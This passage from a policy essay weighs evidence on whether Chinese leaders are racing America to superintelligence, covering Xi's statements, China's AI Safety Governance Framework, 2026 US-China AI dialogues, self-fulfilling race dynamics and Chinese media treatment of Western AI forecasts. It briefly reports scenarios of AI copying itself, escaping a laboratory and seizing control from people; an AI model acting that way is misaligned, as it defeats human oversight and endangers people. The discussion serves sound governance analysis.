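*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, quotes him and develops the argument. They think some of the Americans who talk about a race believe in it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which a group that had inside information and stood to gain from competition overstated a foreign threat.

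They also look at behaviour, and don't see the secrecy and controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They don't think China is obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They doubt that even America has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China. They wrote this before Washington's restrictions of November 2026.

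Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right to me about where the story comes from. Nearly all the evidence about Chinese motives in the four texts is Western, which fits that view. But the story could still be true, whatever Americans' reasons for telling it. The Soviet Union didn't announce in the 1940s that it was racing to build an atomic bomb, so anyone who relied on its public statements would have been surprised when it tested one in 1949. A country that is behind has an extra reason to keep quiet, because talk of racing might persuade its rival to tighten export controls.

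Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge some contrary evidence in a footnote, which cites an October 2025 NBC News report on China starting to talk about superintelligence. Two of those co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, which reached a similar view of China in 2025, so the paper with Rendall isn't independent support for it.

In 2017, long before most American officials had heard of AGI, China set itself the goal of leading in AI innovation, so Americans did not invent the competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes a narrower claim, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. The best evidence against that claim is how China has organised its companies and what it has done about chips, and this evidence would be just as strong if the story of a race had started in Beijing.

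### Could the change still come?

Aschenbrenner could reply that he expected Chinese leaders to recognize AGI's importance late and suddenly, so their indifference in 2026 fits his prediction.

This is a fair reply, but he can't use it indefinitely. If no amount of Chinese indifference could count against the prediction, the prediction would have little content. How much the indifference counts against it depends on when the awakening was supposed to happen.

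Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 50% chance that Chinese leaders will eventually commit fully to a race to superintelligence. If they do, she thinks the decision is equally likely to come in any year from 2025 to 2029. Once 2025 and 2026 have passed without it, her estimate should fall from 50% to about 38%. If she had thought an eventual decision had only a 10% chance of coming by then, her estimate should fall only to about 47%.

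The uneventful record is mild evidence against a late awakening in Beijing and stronger evidence against an early one. It counts more against *AI 2027* than against Aschenbrenner, who gave no date for Beijing's awakening. Kokotajlo's own estimate for the intelligence explosion had slipped by a year before the scenario was published. If the awakening slips by the same amount, it would come in mid-2027.

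The automation of software engineering, one of the triggers Aschenbrenner named, has begun. Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Chinese leaders have had some time to notice this, and their visible response has been to talk to the Americans. If China's laboratories are still competing in the open after another year or two, it will be hard to argue that leaders react to AGI as Aschenbrenner predicted.

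If China changed its policy, outsiders would probably notice. Chinese labs would stop releasing their best models, the government would merge companies or stop their researchers from travelling, and Chinese buyers would take whatever chips they could get. So far, the release of Kimi K3 is evidence against such a change.

China hasn't raced so far, but that doesn't show that its leaders are cautious, because they may simply not believe in superintelligence. *Triple Risk* suggests that policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against an AI that escapes control.

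### What Chinese leaders have said about the danger

Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 are the most authoritative of that year's statements. He told its members that AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities and risks. He wanted China to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi had already used those three adjectives at the Politburo session on AI in 2018, so they are weak evidence of how he reacted to recent models. The emergency systems are more informative, because a government worried only about biased algorithms wouldn't need them. But the official summary doesn't specify what sort of emergency he had in mind.

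The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the uncertainty because it means both safety and security. When officials talk about the *anquan* risks of AI, they could mean misalignment, but they could equally mean hackers, leaked data or chatbots that criticise the Party.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, is similarly ambiguous. One of its 13 points is about safety and recommends assessing risks promptly, testing AI systems, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. Much of the rest is about spreading the benefits of AI through infrastructure, data and use in industry.

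Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the conference would be an early test of how seriously top leaders took the dangers of the most advanced AI, and whether concrete commitments would follow. By that standard the result was mixed. Li Qiang spoke about the risks and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but the plan didn't require any Chinese company to do anything.

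Xi promoted the proposed organisation himself at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that autumn. Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* described the speech as partly an effort to present China as an alternative to the United States on trade. A leader worried about AI would want such a body, but so would one seeking more influence over the rules, particularly if America stayed out.

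The clearest official description of losing control of AI comes from below the top leadership. In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The framework includes the possibility that an AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles.

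The first version, from September 2024, had already described much the same danger. A Chinese government body had put the central fear of *AI 2027* into writing three years before the story's General Secretary becomes "genuinely scared". The story is probably too pessimistic about when the idea reaches Beijing.

I wouldn't put too much weight on this, though. The framework is guidance, and companies can ignore it. A committee drawing up a thorough list of risks may include loss of control because foreign experts do. There is also no evidence that Xi has read the framework. The binding law is vaguer. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for monitoring AI's risks and supervising its safety but sets no limit on how capable a model can be.

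Still, these documents show a gap in Anthropic's portrayal, which mentions worried Chinese experts but not worried leaders. By the time its paper came out in May 2026, Xi had spoken to the Politburo about unprecedented risks from AI, and a body working under a central regulator had described AI taking control from people. Anthropic could reasonably have argued that these statements were only words, but its paper should have mentioned them.

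Aschenbrenner argues that leaders can't learn about AI's danger without learning about its power, and will race once they do. Official Chinese documents have warned of the danger, but no visible race to superintelligence has followed. He could reply that people who write about AI seizing control in a standards document don't really believe it yet. He may be right, but then the warnings are weak evidence that Chinese leaders are aware of the risk at all.

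### The experts behind the warnings

Aschenbrenner doubted that worried scientists would have any say once politicians took over. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents to study the group in China most likely to prove him wrong, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American government institutes that study AI safety.

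The association's leading figures are well connected. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an important adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, and they took a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing China's leaders. They add that policy ideas often reach the Party's leadership mainly through academics.

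This makes it more believable that Chinese safety researchers could frighten the General Secretary, as they do in *AI 2027*. China has researchers who might do this, and some of them already advise the government.

The association has less power than its name suggests. When Singer and colleagues wrote, its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't test models itself, though some of its members did. A few checked whether models could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the members' tests was sometimes unclear. One member was an industrial development centre with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to argue for growth against the experts most concerned about safety.

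They also think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Leaders had signalled concern about safety, but their immediate priority was economic growth. The study concludes that motivation to deal with catastrophic risks "might be limited" in China, "as elsewhere". This fits Anthropic's observation that expert concern hadn't changed what Chinese laboratories do. The comparison with other countries matters because America had renamed its own institute by then, and its government was stressing AI's opportunities over its dangers.

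The association's history also gives some reason to hope that Beijing can be persuaded. A small group of Chinese scientists was worried about AI safety by the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues credit two events in 2023 with making the subject respectable in Chinese policy circles. One was the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which Chinese experts attended. The other was a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Hendrycks may have done more to alert Beijing to catastrophic risk with that statement than with MAIM, though his deterrence paper doesn't mention the statement.

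### What the two governments say they agreed

China accepted one limit on AI in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a big victory for Biden, because China had reportedly spent months resisting any talks on nuclear arms. The agreement shows that Beijing can change its mind. But neither leader gave up much, since few rulers would want to hand that decision to a machine, and neither side can check whether the other complies.

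China's foreign ministry confirmed that Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). Officials held the first session in September. That month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

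| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should make sure AI stays under human control |

The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' versions of the agreement and shows that China's State Council used "AI" instead. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI".

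Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial". A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may therefore focus on chatbots and cyberattacks, and its name is not evidence that either leader expects AI to become far better than people at nearly everything.

The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting even differ from each other. In Yang and Wang's Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), Trump lists super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. Xinhua's English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), leaves that out. In both, Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

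The phrase "under human control" may be a response to fears of misalignment, but China was already using it in October 2023, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It appeared again in the headline of a report on the September summit, *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). This repetition suggests that the phrase is settled policy language, so its use in 2026 isn't evidence that Xi had learned something alarming. In September Xi also proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That is a different problem from misalignment, since a criminal can misuse an AI that does exactly what he tells it.

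According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Neither Chinese account mentions the armed forces in connection with AI. Perhaps Xi agreed to this but didn't want to publicise it, or perhaps Bessent overstated a general remark by Xi about human control. Either way, it would be unwise to cite the agreement as an official Chinese commitment.

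Even a firm promise to have a human approve every strike would have little to do with misalignment, because a country could keep that promise while one of its laboratories trained an AI that nobody could control.

### Who was holding back?

The summits somewhat resemble *AI 2027*, in which China wants limits and American leaders would rather keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had also been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

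But the American side did propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. In *AI 2027*, Washington offers nothing similar when China asks for arms control.

Because China is behind, Xi would also say much the same things whether or not AI frightened him. Calling for human control makes China look responsible and requires no sacrifice until somebody asks China to switch off a particular model. China hasn't publicly offered to delay a model, cap its computing power or let inspectors into a data centre.

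China's Commerce Ministry announced that officials had held the first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs, Beijing may also see it as something to exchange for concessions, as Anthropic's argument about leverage assumes. A more mundane explanation for the setting is that Bessent was already running the trade talks, so adding AI to the agenda was easiest.

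China went ahead with the dialogue without getting everything it had asked for. In August, an account linked to the state broadcaster had set conditions for any "substantive" talks. Either Beijing dropped those conditions or it doesn't regard the talks so far as substantive.

Jeff Ding and others have warned that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation. The Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence against this, because Xi still asked for more coordination on AI there, three days after Washington announced new restrictions. But the leaders had planned the meeting long before the announcement, and Xi made no concessions. Any damage would show up later, if China became less willing to share test results or accept inspections.

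*Superintelligence Strategy* gets the least support from these meetings. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would threaten their survival, they would have good reason to warn Trump against building one. In Shenzhen, Xi did warn the Americans about Taiwan, telling them to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations. But AI came up as a subject for cooperation, along with drugs and online fraud, and nothing in the Chinese accounts suggests that an American project might be unacceptable. Xi could have delivered a threat in private, but a deterrent works better if the other side's officials and companies know about it.

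*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. The lack of a public threat from Beijing is a problem only for that claim, since Dan Hendrycks himself doubted in 2025 that Beijing was thinking about MAIM yet.

### What a costly signal would look like

The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of Chinese leaders' attitudes than any speech. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, so neither government has yet clearly promised to report anything. Either government could easily warn the other about a cyberattack by terrorists, but China would find it much harder to tell Washington that one of its own models had copied itself out of a laboratory, because doing so would reveal the model's capabilities and embarrass the Party.

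If China sent that message anyway, it would be accepting a real disadvantage to reduce a shared danger, and the case for taking Xi's words at face value would be much stronger. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that nobody had noticed a problem, or that officials had decided not to disclose one.

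## Could the portrayals make an AI race more likely?

China wasn't visibly racing to superintelligence in 2026, but a wrong prediction about a rival can come true if enough people act on it. Suppose an American official reads that China will race without caution once it understands AGI. To stay ahead, he loosens safety rules and sets up a secret national project. Chinese officials notice, conclude that America wants superintelligence to dominate them, and start a secret project too. When American spies find out, the official feels that the prediction was right all along.

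Some people in AI safety circles blame Aschenbrenner for encouraging an AI race. Fortune (2025) quotes a former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which is influential in AI safety, complaining that Aschenbrenner's story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### When a prediction can make itself true

The complaint makes sense only for some kinds of contest, such as one with the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed. In their final version, a country gets 5 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. If Washington sees a 50% chance that Beijing will race, holding back is worth 2.5 on average and racing is worth 2, so it holds back. If a persuasive text raises Washington's estimate to 80%, holding back is worth 1 and racing 1.4, so Washington races. Once Beijing is sure of this, it can get 1 by racing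 or 0 by holding back, so it races too, although both governments would have preferred that neither race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Washington would race whether it put the chance of a Chinese race at 10% or 90%. If Aschenbrenner is right that great powers won't be able to resist superintelligence, he did little harm by saying so. If both governments would rather stop together, his essay could help start a race that neither wanted. A text also changes nothing if its readers already believed its claims.

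Americans have acted on a false portrayal of a rival before. In the late 1950s, politicians and defence officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when America had dozens. By about 1970, the Soviet Union did have more than America. The American build-up was probably only part of the reason, because Soviet leaders had also seen how weak their position was during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

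### A threat to the nation or to humanity?

The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a more general reason to worry in his 2023 doctoral thesis on why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. He used the theory of securitisation, according to which a danger becomes a security issue when someone with authority persuades others that it threatens their survival. Governments can then take measures that people wouldn't normally accept, such as the Covid lockdowns.

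Governments concerned with their nation's survival tend to build up their forces and try to stay ahead of rivals, while those concerned with humanity's survival are more likely to accept limits on themselves. Sears examined ten cases, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the loss of biodiversity. Efforts to treat the danger as a common one had at least some success with the ozone hole, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. Where such efforts failed, the great powers had put the threat to the nation ahead of the threat to humanity.

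*Situational Awareness* fits the national pattern. Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and he writes that "the United States must win". Word counts are a crude measure, though, and he would reply that an American lead would protect everyone by giving America time to make its AI safe.

A country that builds a lead in AI because it fears a rival may, for the same reason, be unwilling to use that lead to slow down for safety. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb, and it continued after Germany surrendered. An American government that had spent years and trillions of dollars on beating China might find it just as hard to pause for six months.

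It is less clear that better language would have changed the outcome in the failures Sears describes. Governments that distrust each other will probably describe a danger in national terms and also fail to cooperate, so the distrust could explain both. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviets wouldn't give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. An agreement on superintelligence may be easier because nobody has it yet, but that advantage doesn't depend on how anyone describes the threat.

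### Is the person who gives the warning to blame?

An author can reply that warning of a danger isn't the same as causing it. If everyone who expected China to race kept quiet for fear of starting a race, and they were right, America would be unprepared. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as *AI 2027* is meant to do.

Kokotajlo and colleagues state in an appendix at the end of *AI 2027* that it is a forecast, not a recommendation. They don't endorse many of the actions in either ending, and they say that even the happier one "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for". In a footnote they deny that they mixed prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. The AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a good alternative scenario.

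These are good reasons to believe that the writers didn't want a race, but they can't control what readers do with the story. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that people who want America to accelerate at all costs would use *Situational Awareness* even if Aschenbrenner didn't agree with them.

The reply works less well for the other three texts, because they recommend policies. Aschenbrenner wants a government AI project, Hendrycks and colleagues want America to prepare to sabotage dangerous foreign AI projects, and Anthropic wants tighter chip controls. They wrote to change what Washington does, so they share some responsibility for how Beijing reacts. They could still argue that the policies are justified, but they would have to count a faster Chinese programme among the risks.

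### What has happened in Washington?

JD Vance, the American vice president, provides the clearest example of a senior official discussing one of these texts. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, published an interview with Kokotajlo on 15 May 2025 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*) and one with Vance six days later (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

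Neither ending of *AI 2027* shows Americans living under Chinese AI. In one, America refuses to pause, and an AI that American and Chinese AIs designed together kills nearly everyone. In the other, America slows down and still comes out ahead of China. Vance read a story about misalignment and still talked about losing to China, so his answer looks like good evidence for the critics. But he also didn't dismiss a pause, which is unusual in an administration so keen on winning.

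It's also doubtful that *AI 2027* gave Vance this outlook. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he was already telling an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). The interview shows that he read the scenario, but not that it changed his mind.

The evidence about *Situational Awareness* is similar. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media, and Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around. But Fortune doesn't name an official who made a different decision because of it. An AI governance expert told the magazine that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged ideas that were already widely accepted inside the leading laboratories. If so, officials could have heard the same ideas from the companies that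 were lobbying them.

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The recommendation is close to what Aschenbrenner had proposed, and is the strongest candidate for a case of the portrayals influencing policy. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). But the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it, and offers no evidence that China is racing to build it too.

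Aschenbrenner had predicted only that China would race once its leaders recognized AI's importance, while Helberg said it was already racing. An official who accepts Helberg's claim has no reason to wait or to try to influence Beijing's decision about whether to race. Axios (2025) quotes the commissioners arguing that America shouldn't rely on its intelligence agencies to announce one day that China is further ahead than anyone thought. That worry is reasonable, but it means a lack of evidence for a Chinese race would never be a reason to hold back.

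Congress has heard conflicting accounts of China's AGI ambitions. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. A witness, Mark Beall, told the committee that America was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence (Beall, 2025). Ten months later, Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told the same committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.*, 2026).

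Lawmakers at the 2025 hearing feared AI as well as China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or America might lose control of an AI, and Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. None of the lawmakers Transformer quotes mentions any of the four texts. Some may have got ideas from the texts indirectly, since the AI Futures Project says congressional staffers have played its tabletop exercise. But nobody has traced a bill or a budget to that exercise.

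American policy hasn't followed Aschenbrenner's advice very closely either. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 the government had loosened export controls and hadn't used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to set up his project. In November, Washington moved to restrict chip rentals abroad, which addressed a gap Anthropic had complained about, but the House had voted to close that gap before Anthropic's paper came out.

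So there is good evidence that powerful Americans read these texts, but very little that the texts changed what they did. That evidence may understate the effect, because officials rarely say where their ideas come from, and an essay can make a race seem natural even if nobody cites it. The rest of the argument has even less support so far. More than two years after *Situational Awareness*, China still has no visible national project to build superintelligence.

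### What Chinese readers are told

The texts could also affect China without changing American policy. A Chinese reader of *Situational Awareness* learns that an influential writer wants America to have a decisive lead over China, and might reasonably decide that China needs to hurry. Two studies of Chinese media suggest that many readers there don't get that message.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analyses 61 sources from mainland Chinese coverage of *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected the coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He doesn't give a separate figure for how often coverage of the two older texts mentions US–China competition.

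| Text | Chinese articles | Likely readers | Articles mentioning US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No figure |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No figure |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | No total | 43% |

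The gap between 60% and 18% amounts to roughly nine articles, because there were only 20 or so on each of the two most popular texts. The gap may exist because competition with China is hard to remove from the plot of *AI 2027*, whereas an editor can drop Amodei's remarks about the Party and keep the rest of his essay.

Some editors removed or changed passages about China or the Party. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, removed everything about China from its timeline of *AI 2027*. It also described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he wants to stop China from buying American chips.

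Duff classifies 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the text. He describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. But the 85% figure doesn't show that anyone agreed with the warnings, because an outlet that summarises an essay to attract readers would also count as neutral. Some readers did take the danger seriously. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car goes over a cliff.

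The earlier, smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, closely examines nine items from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the scenario came out. It found the same pattern of cuts, but the two studies aren't fully independent because both include AI Era's edited timeline. Most of the nine items had tiny audiences. The most faithful retelling, which called *AI 2027* science fiction and so could mention Taiwan and the theft of the model, had 24 views two weeks later.

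The large exception was a Zhihu discussion with more than 155,000 views, where people seem to have read the original and many objected to its portrayal of China. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants, and some wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on America. We can't infer what the Party would do from a few anonymous commenters, but critics of the race scenarios fear this reaction. By removing the passages about China, editors may have avoided provoking a much larger audience in the same way.

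Many Chinese readers have therefore seen the warning that people could lose control of AI, but not the claim that their own leaders will race recklessly towards it. This could spread awareness of the risk. Duff cites research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, showing that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and feed them into rule-making. Duff also thinks the coverage makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced AI without knowing that they might lose control of it.

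Some cuts also remove the warning. One person uploaded only the first 46 minutes of Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander to the video site Bilibili, leaving out the parts on misalignment and racing China. Coverage that keeps the warning also includes predictions of how powerful AI will be. AI Era's edited timeline, for example, still has AGI arriving in July 2027. Aschenbrenner would expect an official who believed that to want AGI for China, whether or not the article mentioned America.

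Neither study can establish who decided on the cuts. Both suggest that writers and editors probably censored themselves, because the originals were freely accessible in mainland China even though *AI 2027* describes a coup against the Party. Duff adds that editors may have thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics. The earlier study suggests watching for whether Beijing starts to block foreign forecasts more consistently and promote an official line of its own, which it might do if it came to see AGI as a matter of national security. Duff saw no such line in May 2026, which fits the other signs that the leadership hadn't joined a race. However, censors may ignore long essays that won't cause protests.

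Media coverage is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders read. State-affiliated outlets hardly covered the four texts, apart from The Paper, which reported on two of them, and a state-backed think tank that discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. But officials' staff can read the originals, and the Party has long circulated internal reports on foreign affairs that the public never sees. Leaders may therefore know the passages that editors removed for the public. At least some officials know how Amodei talks about China, because the foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering in September 2026.
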